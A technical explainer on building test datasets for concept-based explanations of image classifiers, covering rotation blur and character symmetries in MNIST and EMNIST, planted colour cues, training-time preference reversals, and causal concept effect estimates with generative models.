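Unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, most pixels land between the grid points, so the software has to estimate new values, a step known as interpolation. The common bilinear method takes a weighted average of the four nearest source pixels. If the point lies a fraction $a$ of the way across and $b$ of the way down between them, its value is

$$g = (1-a)(1-b)\,g_{00} + a(1-b)\,g_{10} + (1-a)b\,g_{01} + ab\,g_{11}$$

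Halfway between a white pixel (255) and a black neighbour (0), the result is 127.5, so sharp edges turn grey.

Rotated MNIST, a common benchmark for testing classifiers under changed conditions, uses angles of 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, according to *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021). Every rotation except 0 degrees requires interpolation, which blurs the image, so only the upright digits stay sharp. A network could therefore separate upright from rotated digits by sharpness alone, and an explanation that attributed its decisions to rotation would identify the wrong concept.

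The simplest remedy is to use only quarter and half turns. An experiment that requires smaller angles can rotate both groups. *Seq-to-Final* (2024), a benchmark for models applied to gradually changing data, rotates images 30 degrees clockwise for some classes and 30 degrees anticlockwise for others. Both groups undergo the same amount of interpolation, so blur no longer separates them.

It also helps to rotate images before shrinking them. Dankworth and colleagues rotated their drawn shapes on the large canvas, then shrank them to 28 pixels, so the shrinking smoothed rotated and unrotated shapes alike. Real letters can be treated the same way, because EMNIST's source scans measure 128 by 128 pixels.

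For ordinary MNIST files, one can at least measure the effect of blur by rotating an upright digit by the planned angle, rotating it back, and recording how much the classifier's output changes. The resulting digit is upright but slightly more blurred than a rotated one, because it has been interpolated twice. If the output changes almost as much as it does for a real rotation, the supposed rotation effect could be mostly blur.

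Small rotations can also change explanations more than large ones. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) found that the length of concept-based explanations changed more after a 10-degree rotation than after a 180-degree one. One possible reason is interpolation, which alters pixel values at 10 degrees but isn't needed at 180. The paper instead suggests that the geometry of the learned concepts is responsible, but it did not examine which concepts had changed.

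Rotation clips letters more than digits. An MNIST digit fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels. The corners of the box are 14.1 pixels from the centre and the edges of the frame are 14 pixels from it, so a well-centred digit stays almost entirely inside the frame at every angle. Cohen and colleagues made the EMNIST characters as large as possible within an empty border of 2 pixels, so a letter can fill 24 by 24 pixels. Its corners are then 17 pixels from the centre. They start to leave the frame at a turn of about 11 degrees, and at 45 degrees they stick out by 3 pixels.

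How much ink disappears depends on the letter, because Z and N have strokes in the corners and O does not. Missing ink could therefore reveal both that an image is rotated and which letter it shows. An experimenter can prevent this by placing every image, including the upright ones, in a frame of at least 34 by 34 pixels, rotating it, and shrinking the result to 28 by 28. This reduces a 24-pixel letter to about 20 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit.

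The natural slant of handwriting limits how small a planted rotation can usefully be. If some writers slant their digits by 15 degrees, a planted rotation of 10 degrees will leave many "rotated" digits straighter than "upright" ones. The labels then show which digits the code rotated, but not reliably which ones look tilted.

### Characters that change class or barely change

A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so half-turned sixes in a training set are in effect mislabelled nines. A 0 given a half turn is labelled "rotated", but almost nothing in the image shows it. Letters have more such cases, especially in EMNIST's Letters set, where capital and small forms share a class.

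| Characters | After a quarter turn | After a half turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wider than tall | Almost unchanged |
| 1 | A horizontal bar | Almost unchanged |
| 8 | Lies on its side | Almost unchanged |
| 6 and 9 | Lie on their sides | Change places |
| N and Z | Change places | Almost unchanged |
| M and W | Can look like E | Change places |
| n and u | Can look like C | Change places |
| b and q, d and p | Lie on their sides | Change places |

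These symmetries limit how well any method can detect rotation. Suppose a probe set has equal numbers of all ten digits, with half of each upside down, and the symmetries are exact. Images of 0, 1 and 8 then contain no information about orientation. An image that looks like a 6 is equally likely to be an upright 6 or an upside-down 9, and the same ambiguity applies to images that look like a 9. Even a perfect detector must therefore guess on half of the images, which limits its expected accuracy to 75%. The shortfall from 100% is due to the data and shouldn't be blamed on the explanation method.

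A quarter turn solves the problem for 6, 8 and 9. Zeros are less reliable because a round 0 looks much the same at any angle, so it is safer to leave them out or keep them as a control. If turning a round 0 barely changes the classifier's output, an explanation that attributes a large effect to rotation on that image is wrong.

A quarter turn swaps N and Z, and a half turn hardly changes them. Turning images 45 degrees in both directions also fails, because an N turned one way matches a Z turned the other way. A 30-degree turn keeps them apart, provided the frame is enlarged first. M and W need a quarter turn, and E must not be among the classes. It is easier to choose letters such as F, G and R, which change visibly under both quarter and half turns without becoming another capital. EMNIST's By_Class set labels capitals and lower-case letters separately, so the capitals can be used alone.

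A classifier can help to find the remaining lookalikes. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) used one to find ambiguous digits. It rotated each of MNIST's 60,000 training images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and kept a copy if the classifier assigned it to some digit with a confidence of at least 0.9999. Of the 180,000 copies, 22,483 passed, or about 12%. To build a clean rotation dataset, one would apply the same filter, discard the source images of the copies that pass, and draw replacements that keep the label proportions the same. A lower threshold would catch more lookalikes. Viewing a sample of the copies that pass would be useful, since a network trained on upright digits can assign very high confidence to a shape that no person would read as a digit.

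The usual EMNIST files store each image transposed, with rows and columns swapped, so the letters appear mirrored and on their sides. A quarter turn makes the letters upright but leaves them mirrored, because no rotation can undo a reflection. Swapping rows and columns once, before planting anything, corrects both problems. Checking a few Fs and Rs before the swap shows whether the loading software has already made it, and checking them again afterwards confirms that the letters are the right way round.

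A network can learn transposed letters about as well as upright ones, so the mistake won't show in its accuracy. It matters when the probe images come from another source. If an analyst fits a CAV for "horizontal" to normally oriented drawings and applies it to a network trained on the raw files, the direction will correspond to strokes that are vertical in the letters as originally written.

### Rotation and colour in the same images

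Several datasets combine rotation with colour to test whether classifiers still work when conditions change. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) builds one as a grid. Cells in the same row share a rotation angle and differ only in how often colour disagrees with the label. The dataset uses all 70,000 MNIST digits, with a quarter deliberately mislabelled so that shape cannot predict the label perfectly.

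The grid would also work for testing explanations, with a separate network for each cell. Along a row, the reference effect of colour should change while the angle and blur stay the same, and a good explanation has to follow that change. Between rows, the angle changes while the colour rule stays the same. If the reference effect of colour also stays the same but the explanation's value for it changes, the method is responding to rotation.

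The order of rotation and colouring can matter. The 2026 dataset rotates the grey digit first and then copies it into two colour channels. On a black background, the reverse order would give the same result up to rounding. But *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors* (2022) colours both the digit and the background. Rotating such an image after colouring it usually leaves black triangles in the corners, which would reveal the rotation even without the digit.

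That dataset uses training angles of 0, ±22.5 and ±45 degrees and test angles of 0, ±65 and ±75 degrees. (The paper gives the number of training angles as four but lists five.) The difference between training and test angles is useful for testing whether a classifier generalises, but it would complicate a test of explanations. A CAV fitted to digits turned by at most 45 degrees may not describe a digit turned by 75 degrees, so a failure could be due to the new angle rather than the method.

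*Failing Conceptually* (2021) comes closer to testing explanations, because it uses concepts to explain how a test set differs from the training data. It rotates images, creates a colour imbalance (for instance, by removing all red objects), or combines different kinds of change. The changes affect 10%, 50% or 100% of the test data, in samples of 10 to 10,000 images. However, it explains the difference between two sets of images, not a classifier's reliance on colour or rotation.

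In all these designs rotation carries little or no information about the class. If both concepts are to predict the class, a new difficulty arises. Suppose 90% of threes and 10% of eights are red, the same proportions are rotated, and colour and rotation are independent within each class. Then 41% of all images are both red and rotated, where 25% would be expected if the two concepts were unrelated, and their correlation is

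$$\phi_{\text{red, rotated}} = \frac{0.41 - 0.25}{0.25} = 0.64$$

Rearranging the images cannot remove the correlation between colour and rotation. Each property covers 90% of the threes, so at least 80% of the threes must be both red and rotated, and the correlation can't fall below 0.6. Colour and rotation can be uncorrelated overall only if each occurs in at most 75% of the threes and at least 25% of the eights. With stronger cues, the training set can't be balanced in this way, so the probe set has to be.

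Overall accuracy does not show which cue the network uses either. In the 90% design with independent cues, a network reaches 90% accuracy whether it uses colour, rotation or both. Using both doesn't help because the cues agree on 82% of images, where they are almost always right, and disagree on the other 18%, where each is right half the time. Telling these networks apart requires paired renderings.

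### Preferences that change during training

Even with a clean rotation, the correct explanation may depend on when training stops. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) studied which parts of the data a network learns first. On MNIST, the network had to detect whether a digit was rotated, not which digit it was. The digits were split into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, called + and −. Each group had its own rotation angle, and one experiment used 45 and −90 degrees.

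In that experiment, half of the digits in each group were rotated. Group + made up only 10% of the data, but its images had higher contrast. The spread of their pixel values, $\sqrt{\Delta}$, was 1, compared with 0.2 for group −. A small network with 200 hidden units learned group + faster, but later in training it did better on group −. The curves are averages over 100 runs.

Their theory, worked out for a linear classifier on artificial data, predicts this reversal. Early on, the error falls faster for the group with the larger spread, here by a factor of about five if the two groups follow nearly the same rule. In the end the group's size matters as well. With small learning steps, the classifier finally does better on the group with the larger product of share and spread:

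$$0.1 \times 1 = 0.10 \quad \text{for group +}, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18 \quad \text{for group −}$$

Jain and colleagues then rotated 30% of group + and 70% of group −. This added an earlier phase that favoured group −, so the preference changed twice, from − to + and back to −. The first phase makes intuitive sense because 66% of all images are now rotated, and a network that has learned only to answer "rotated" is right on 70% of group − but only 30% of group +.

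The choice of angles may have made rotation easier to detect in one group, because a 45-degree turn normally requires interpolation, which blurs the image, and a 90-degree turn does not. Blur is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the theory predicts reversals in data without images, and further experiments on CIFAR10 photographs and CelebA faces also showed reversals.

The theory also covers a misleading cue of the kind that planted colour provides. Let $v$ be the strength of the cue, $\Delta$ the spread of the data and $\eta$ the learning rate. The classifier picks up the cue and the true rule on two different timescales:

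$$\tau_{\text{cue}} = \frac{1}{\eta\,(v + \Delta)}, \qquad \tau_{\text{rule}} = \frac{1}{\eta\,\Delta}$$

In one of their examples, the cue alone classifies 90% of the images correctly, as colour does in the digit design above. With $v = 16$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the timescales are 0.12 and 20, so the classifier learns the cue about 160 times as fast as the true rule. Later it follows the true rule and almost entirely stops using the cue. Unlike this linear model, which trains on a new example at every step and can learn the true rule almost perfectly, a deep network trained repeatedly on a few thousand digits may continue to rely partly on colour.

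"This network relies on colour" might be correct after 500 training steps and false after 50,000, even though the images and their proportions are the same. The reference effect therefore has to come from the same checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, as the explanation. Testing on the early checkpoint alone would still pass a method that always ranks colour above rotation, regardless of what the network relies on.

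A better test saves perhaps ten checkpoints, closely spaced at the start and further apart later. At each one, it measures the reference effects of colour and rotation and runs the explanation method. If the measured effects change order after 3,000 steps, the explanation's ranking should change at about the same point. Jain and colleagues measured errors in each group, not the effect of each concept, so the concept effects may not reverse when the group errors do. Paired renderings are needed to check whether they do.

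### Strokes from annotation and from discovery

Letters already contain nameable parts, such as bars and loops, so researchers can study concepts in them without planting any. In *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026) annotated the EMNIST letters with seven concepts: curve, vertical, horizontal, diagonal, loop, two-part and symmetric. They trained a model on letters, froze it, and used it to classify MNIST digits by comparing them with five stored examples per digit. They added new examples for each new rotation angle. A separate output, the concept read-out, estimated which of the seven concepts each digit had.

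Every image of a letter has the same annotations. Images in the class E are labelled curve, horizontal, loop and symmetric, which describes a small "e", but the class also contains capital Es, which normally have a vertical stroke and neither a curve nor a loop. The seven labels give the 26 letters only 20 distinct codes, because a and o share one, as do c and u, i and l, w and x, and the trio h, n and r. Narayanan and colleagues also flipped each label with probability 0.1 whenever they used it in training. All seven labels remain unflipped with probability $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$, so the model was trained on the intended code less than half of the time.

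Rotation makes some of these labels ambiguous. A vertical stroke becomes diagonal after a turn of 45 degrees and horizontal after 90. When Narayanan and colleagues warped training letters, they kept the original concept labels, so "vertical" means roughly "vertical in the undistorted letter". This suits their goal of recognising a character despite distortion, but it would be the wrong label for testing whether a method detects vertical strokes in the image as it appears. Anyone who plants rotation in annotated letters has to recompute such labels or choose concepts that rotation doesn't change, such as "line".

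Class-level annotations can show whether a read-out agrees with the table, but a disagreement may be due to an error in the table. In the run with the largest drop, the model's accuracy on 2s and 3s fell from 80% to 56% when 6s and 7s were added. Of the 108 newly misclassified images, 92 were 2s that the model now classified as 7s. Most of these 2s had a read-out like the code for the letter z, with horizontal and diagonal strokes and no curve. The digit table gives every 2 a curve, so a read-out without one counts as wrong for an angular 2, even if it describes the image correctly.

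In the same case, 72% of the previously correct 2s with a z-like read-out became errors, compared with 25% of the other previously correct 2s. Three of the five stored 7s also had a z-like read-out. This is fairly good evidence that the read-out describes the kind of 2 that the model confuses with a 7. It does not show that the missing curve caused the errors, because angular 2s may resemble 7s in other ways, and Narayanan and colleagues cannot yet edit a concept and observe the new prediction.

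They did test whether the seven concepts were enough by giving the classifier only the read-outs. It kept 97% of the model's above-chance performance on upright digits and 92% on rotated ones. Of 25,000 rotated test images, 2,120 were classified correctly with the full internal representation but incorrectly with the concepts alone. The most common of these errors was classifying an open-topped 4 as a 7. The table gives 7 a diagonal stroke, but many people write that stroke almost vertically.

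Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, used no concept labels at all. They trained a classifier on the letters A to F, and then a second network that compresses each letter into a few numbers and redraws it. Three of those numbers are on-off switches. Each switch $\gamma_i$ is multiplied by a number $\alpha_i$ that describes the form of a stroke, such as its length:

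$$\psi_i = \gamma_i\,\alpha_i$$

If the switch is 0, the stroke disappears whatever its length. Seven other numbers describe the rest of the letter, including its width and slant. Training rewards accurate redrawing and high mutual information between the switches and the predicted class. It penalises switches that change many pixels, or that add ink in one place while removing it in another.

The three switches turned out to control a bottom, a middle and a right stroke. For an E, removing the bottom stroke changes the prediction to F, removing the middle stroke changes it to C, and adding a right stroke changes it to B. The penalties were essential because without them, one switch in a similar experiment on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 replaced a 4, 7 or 9 with a 1. That has a large effect on the prediction but doesn't explain what makes a digit a 1.

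Unlike the annotations, this method can verify that changing a stroke changes the prediction. The two redrawn letters serve as paired renderings. However, a network draws both, so other details may change along with the stroke, and the result applies directly only to the redrawn letters. There is also no list of the strokes the classifier uses, so nobody can tell whether the method has missed one.

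Different runs can find different concepts, and only people can judge whether a concept is meaningful. Tran and colleagues warn that a user could keep retraining until a favourite concept appears. The penalties made the results more consistent, but the comparison covered only the best four of ten runs for each dataset. With planted concepts, the researcher fixes the name and the exact change to the image before running any method, so it is easier to detect when someone has picked a convenient run.

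Tran and colleagues' method would probably struggle to discover planted rotation. Turning a letter removes ink in one place, adds it in another and changes many pixels, so both of the method's penalties apply. Changing red to green poses a similar problem because it lowers one colour channel and raises another. However, Tran and colleagues designed the penalties for grey images and expected other kinds of data to need different ones. On their letters, the method placed slant among the variations that do not affect the prediction. Testing it on letters whose rotation does affect the prediction would show whether it can find such a concept.

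## Measuring how much colour changes a digit classifier's output

Repainting one digit and recording how the classifier's output changes gives a reference effect for that image. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, which appeared in 2019 and in a revised version in 2020, Goyal and colleagues use the average of such changes as an explanation in its own right. For a classifier $f$, an image $I$ and a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define

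$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid do(C{=}1)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid do(C{=}0)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The term "do" comes from causal inference and means that somebody sets the concept instead of selecting images that already have it. If a classifier gives "three" an average probability of 0.70 when every test digit is red and 0.55 when every test digit is green, the causal concept effect of red on "three" is 0.15. With only two classes, the effect on "eight" is −0.15, because the two probabilities add to 1.

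The average can cover any set of images. To find out what drives a classifier's mistakes, one could average over only the images it gets wrong. The average can be near zero even when colour matters, since red might raise the score of thick threes and lower that of thin ones by the same amount.

The definition is easy to apply to planted colour, because changing the ink colour changes nothing else in the image. It is harder to apply to faces. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), for example, setting "young" to false also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. For text, the benchmark *LIBERTy* (2026) scores explanations of language models against a version of the effect for single inputs, in tasks such as CV screening.

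With more than two colours, "absent" has no single meaning, because a digit that isn't red could be green, blue or anything else. One natural extension compares each of $K$ colours with the average of the others:

$$\mathrm{Effect}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid do(C{=}c)\right] - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{c' \neq c} \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid do(C{=}c')\right]$$

Suppose the same digits get an average probability of 0.9 for "three" in red, 0.6 in green and 0.6 in blue. Compared with the mean of the other two colours, red has an effect of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and green has an effect of 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. Green's negative effect comes entirely from the comparison with red, because repainting the blue digits green does not change the average. The average for each colour is therefore worth keeping alongside the differences.

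### Why unedited images give a different answer

One shortcut is to subtract the classifier's average output on green images from its average output on red ones, without altering the images. Goyal and colleagues use this as a baseline and call it ConExp, short for conditional expectation.

In the earlier digit design, 90% of the threes and 10% of the eights are red. A classifier that recognises every digit by its shape has an average output for "three" of 0.9 on the red images, because 90% of them are threes, and 0.1 on the green ones. ConExp, the difference between these averages, is 0.8, but the true effect of colour is 0 because repainting a digit would not change the output.

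Now take a second classifier that does use colour a little. It gives "three" these probabilities:

| Digit | Red | Green |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Repainting a digit from green to red adds 0.10 to the output in both rows, so the true effect is 0.10. On the images as they occur, the average output is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87 for red and 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.13 for green. ConExp is therefore 0.74, which is lower than for the classifier that ignores colour. In this example, ConExp equals the colour effect plus 0.8 times the shape effect, or 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.80, so most of it comes from shape.

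Comparing red with green separately within each digit gives 0.10 both times, which is correct. This is a simple case of backdoor adjustment, a causal inference method that here means comparing images that agree on every other relevant concept, then averaging the comparisons. It works because the shuffled list assigned colours at random within each digit. It would not work if every three were red, since there would be no green threes for comparison. For photographs, nobody has a complete list of the relevant concepts. Goyal and colleagues concede this but think controlling for some is usually better than controlling for none.

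### A colour cue with adjustable strength

Drawing each image's colour from a distribution allows the strength of the colour cue to be varied smoothly. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) gave each of the ten MNIST digits its own mean colour and drew the colour of every training image from a normal distribution around that mean. They built seven versions of the dataset, with variances from 0.02 to 0.05 in steps of 0.005. Each test image got one of the ten means at random, with the same variation around it, so colour does not predict the digit in the test set. The revised CaCE paper uses digits coloured in this way and groups the colours into 13 values, which gives a short list of colours to compare instead of a continuous range.

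A smaller variance makes the bias stronger because the colours of different digits overlap less. The mean colour for 1 is teal, with red, green and blue values of (0, 128, 128), and the mean for 3 is a similar blue, (0, 149, 182). On a scale from 0 to 1, the two are 0.23 apart. If the variances refer to that scale, the standard deviation in each channel is 0.14 in the most biased version and 0.22 in the least biased one. Someone choosing between 1 and 3 from the colour alone would then be right about 79% of the time in the most biased version and 69% in the least biased one. Colours that are further apart, such as red and teal, remain easy to distinguish throughout the range, so even the "least biased" version is strongly biased for most pairs of digits.

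*Learning Not to Learn* also reports an early intervention on colour. Kim, Kim and their co-authors repainted all the test digits in shades of a single class's colour and recorded which digits an ordinary network predicted. The wrong answers were concentrated in particular classes, and the pattern was similar for the colours of 1 and 3. This shows that the predictions depended on colour, but they did not calculate an effect size. They aimed to train networks that ignore colour.

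A network can classify every new image from the same source correctly and still rely on colour. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) made images of three MNIST digits in which the hue of the ink follows the size of the number. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 examples classified every held-out image correctly. But after a single digit was edited, their answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which hue-based labels differ from shape-based ones.

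Khanzadeh and colleagues then asked how many edits it takes to find out what a network responds to. Their procedure starts with a set of candidate accounts of the network, such as "responds to shape" and "responds to hue". It repeatedly picks an edit on which the candidates disagree and discards those that predicted the wrong result, stopping when no permitted edit can separate the rest. It took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The result is guaranteed only if a correct account was among the candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, the guarantees covering that unit could fail without warning. Testing 20 extra random edits refuted 69% of these guarantees.

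### Generating the missing image

Datasets without planted concepts usually have no code that can produce the same image with one concept changed. Goyal and colleagues instead use a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained on images with class and concept labels. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, $z$, and the decoder redraws the image from $z$ and the two labels. Ideally, $z$ holds everything the labels leave out, such as the slant and thickness of a stroke, so changing only the concept label should change only the concept.

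They use the VAE in two ways:

- Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. It draws a random $z$, fixes the class label, and produces one image with the concept and one without. The classifier scores both, and the average difference over many draws is the estimate.
- EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image. The encoder finds its $z$, the decoder redraws it with the other concept label, and the classifier scores the original and the redrawn version. This also gives an effect for a single image or for a chosen group of images, such as the classifier's mistakes.

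In EncDec-CaCE, one image of each pair is real and the other comes from the decoder. If the decoder blurs the image, the blur can change the classifier's score even when the colour has no effect. In Dec-CaCE, both images come from the decoder, so some of its flaws cancel out, but the classifier is then tested only on generated images.

Either method can also work on activations from a middle layer of the classifier instead of pixels. The VAE then has fewer numbers to reproduce, but the method needs access to the classifier's internal activations.

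### How close the estimates came

The simplest test used images of a single bar. The class was the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the planted concept was its colour, red or green. The classifier was a small network with three fully connected layers. Goyal and colleagues could recolour every bar exactly, so they knew the true effect of colour on the classifier's output.

With 60% of the horizontal and 40% of the vertical bars in red, the true effect was 0. The two VAE estimates were 0 and 0.021, while ConExp gave 0.213. That is almost exactly the 0.2 one would expect from a classifier that ignores colour. TCAV scored 0.766. With stronger correlations, the results for the horizontal class were:

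| Red horizontal / red vertical bars | TCAV | ConExp | EncDec-CaCE | Dec-CaCE | True effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% / 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.304 | 0.592 | 0.585 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.967 | 0.987 | 0.262 | 0.491 | 0.476 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.968 | 0.699 | 0.041 | 0.444 | 0.395 |

Dec-CaCE is off by 0.02 on average in these three rows, compared with 0.28 for EncDec-CaCE and 0.41 for ConExp. In the last row, EncDec-CaCE misses nearly all of a substantial effect and does worse than ConExp. A TCAV score does not estimate a difference in probability, so a score of 1.000 next to a true effect of 0.585 is not necessarily an error. The score of 0.766 for a colour that has no effect is more concerning.

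Goyal and colleagues also describe a network trained on bars with the same 90% and 10% split as the digits earlier. Given enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, so colour's true effect on its output was 0. TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0. An unbalanced probe set can produce this result, as the two-unit example showed.

The second test pasted a cut-out object from the COCO photo collection onto pictures of places, always at the same size and position. The class is the type of place, and the concept is whether the object is there. Random pairs of places were often so different that the classifier ignored the object, so Goyal and colleagues chose the two hardest to tell apart, "bathroom" and "shower".

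These are the effects on the score for "bathroom":

| Object in bathrooms / showers | True effect | Dec-CaCE, pixels | EncDec-CaCE, pixels | Dec-CaCE, activations | EncDec-CaCE, activations | ConExp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% / 40% | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.150 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.489 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.437 | 0.343 | 0.639 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.584 | 0.520 | 0.557 | 0.498 | 0.376 | 0.711 |
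| 99% / 1% | 0.611 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.514 | 0.423 | 0.741 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.226 | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.152 | 0.082 | 0.365 |
| Average error | | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.141 | 0.124 |

TCAV scored 0.750 in the first row and 1.000 in all the others, so its scores did not reflect the variation in the true effect, which ranged from 0.226 to 0.611. The pixel estimates were good, but EncDec-CaCE on activations had a larger average error than ConExp. ConExp's estimates were always too high and those of EncDec-CaCE on activations always too low, so the choice between them depends partly on whether overestimating or underestimating the effect would be worse.

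The classifier for the photographs was ResNet-50, a much deeper network already trained to recognise 100 types of place. It relied on the planted cue more than the small network for the bars did at 60% / 40% (0.077 against 0) and at 98% / 2% (0.584 against 0.476), but less at 99% / 50% (0.226 against 0.395). Because the two networks were trained on different images, we can't tell from these figures whether depth affects how much a classifier relies on a planted cue.

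### Errors that come from the generator

A bad generator can make the estimate too large or too small. Suppose a classifier ignores colour, and most green digits in the training data are eights. If the VAE turns one in five threes into an eight when making it green, the estimated effect of red on "three" is about 0.2 instead of 0. If the classifier relies on colour but the VAE leaves many digits red when it should make them green, the estimate is too small.

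Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. The effect of a class label on the score for that class should be large, and the effect of a random dummy label, assigned by coin toss, should be close to zero. They point out that passing these checks does not prove an estimate right. The VAE in the first example could pass both, because it has learned what threes and eights look like and a random label is unrelated to either digit. The dummy label tests whether the method reports effects that don't exist, but it doesn't test the harder case, where a concept usually occurs together with a class.

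More training images of the same kind would not necessarily help. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that ordinary images almost never determine what an edited image should look like. Two generators can fit the same faces equally well, yet only one adds grey hair after the same edit.

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) measured the size of such errors for coloured digits in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*. They used several generators to change a digit's hue, then used separate networks to read the hue and the digit from the result. Hue runs from 0 to 1, and a point here is 0.01. When hue was unrelated to the digit in the training data, three VAEs missed the requested hue by 1.3 to 1.5 points on average. When each digit had its own narrow range of hues, the error rose to between 10 and 14 points. The mean hues of successive digits were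 10 points apart, so the average error was at least as large as the gap between one digit's colour and the next. The digit stayed recognisable about 99% of the time.

Monteiro and colleagues gave a random hue to 1% of the training images, about 600 in a set of MNIST's size, and resampled the data so that these rare combinations of digit and hue came up more often. The VAEs' errors fell to between 2.0 and 3.1 points. Without these exceptions, resampling only reduced the errors to between 6.4 and 7.3 points, because it cannot add missing combinations. The 10% of green threes in the earlier digit design therefore help a generator as well as the classifier.

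Goyal and colleagues also found a possible reason for the low EncDec-CaCE estimates. On small face images, a larger VAE that kept all 42 groups of encoded numbers from the original often failed to change the smile to match a new "smiling" label, with an F1 score of 0.848 for that label. Keeping only 8 groups raised the score to 0.933, but when the label was left unchanged, the redrawn image's distance from the original rose from 3.7 to 20.9 on their scale. If the encoded numbers for a red bar still contain its colour, changing the label to green may likewise have little effect, though they did not test this explanation.

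A generator can also misrepresent which property depends on which. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, built coloured MNIST images from known rules. In one dataset, the digit determines the likely colours of both the stroke and the background. They compared a generator that includes the direction of these links with one that includes only the fact that the properties are related. When used to change the stroke colour, the second generator also changed the background and shifted 17% of the probability to a different digit. Changing the digit is especially damaging to an estimate of the colour effect, because the classifier may be responding to the new digit. Specifying the direction helped only if it was right. When they reversed the assumed links in another dataset, the generator that used them did as badly in each test as the worse of its two competitors.

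Newer diffusion models produce much sharper images than these VAEs, but they can also change attributes that should stay the same. Users often increase guidance, a setting that makes the model follow a request more closely. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that this strengthens every attribute in the request, including those meant to stay as they were. In one test on faces, a strongly guided model raised a classifier's detection score for the requested smile by 12.9 points, but also raised the score for "male" by 3.0. Guiding the attributes to be changed separately from those to be kept gave changes of 13.1 and −1.5 points, so the unwanted change shrank but did not disappear.

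Removing an object avoids some of these problems, since only part of the image has to be redrawn. In *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026), a multimodal language model names the concepts in a photograph, a second model marks each concept's pixels, and a third fills the gap with plausible background. The concept's effect is the resulting drop in the class score. In their example of a parrot class, "macaw" and "plumage" had very large effects and "beak" and "eye" very small ones. Part of this difference may reflect area, because erasing the macaw erases the whole bird. The method is a poor fit for planted colour because the red pixels in a red 3 are also the pixels that form the 3, so removing one concept removes the other.

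Digits with planted colour offer a direct test of any generator that can recolour them. The researcher uses the generator to turn a red 3 green, renders the same 3 in green with the original code, and runs the classifier on both green images. If the outputs differ, the generator has introduced an error into the estimate of colour's effect for that image. Comparing the two images may show whether it got the colour wrong, blurred the stroke or changed the digit.

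## Digit colour as a decisive, useless or rare cue

Colour can be important to one digit classifier and unimportant to another with the same architecture. An explanation method tested with only one colour rule may therefore have passed by giving the same explanation every time. Three experiments used different rules: a colour code for every digit, six colours that should not matter, and red ink on a single pair of digits.

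### Two colours for every digit

*Cause and Effect*, by Mohammad Nokhbeh Zaeem and Majid Komeili, describes two versions of coloured MNIST. In the first, each digit has its own pair of colours and each image gets one of the two at random, so colour always identifies the digit. In the second, each image gets any of the colours at random, so colour carries no information about the digit. They trained an AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, on each version.

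The concept to detect is a colour pair, for instance "either of the two colours of 1". They put the two colours of each pair as far apart as possible, so that no flat boundary in colour space separates one digit's pair from another's. Suppose 1 has red and cyan, and 0 has green and magenta. As mixtures of light, these four colours form the corners of a rectangle:

| | Red light on, green off | Green light on, red off |
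|---|---|---|
| **Blue light off** | red (digit 1) | green (digit 0) |
| **Blue light on** | magenta (digit 0) | cyan (digit 1) |

The two colours of a digit sit at opposite corners, like the tigers and zebras in the example from Crabbé and van der Schaar. A straight line can cut off one corner or split the rectangle into two sides, but it cannot put red and cyan on one side and green and magenta on the other. To see why, let a linear classifier give each colour $c$ a score $s(c) = w \cdot c + b$. With colours written as (red, green, blue), both pairs add up to white:

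$$(1,0,0) + (0,1,1) = (0,1,0) + (1,0,1) = (1,1,1)$$

It follows that $s(\text{red}) + s(\text{cyan}) = s(\text{green}) + s(\text{magenta})$. If both colours of 1 scored above zero and both colours of 0 below it, one side of this equation would be positive and the other negative.

A CAV fitted by subtracting averages has no direction in this case, because both pairs average to the same mid-grey and the difference is zero. In a real sample, the difference is just noise.

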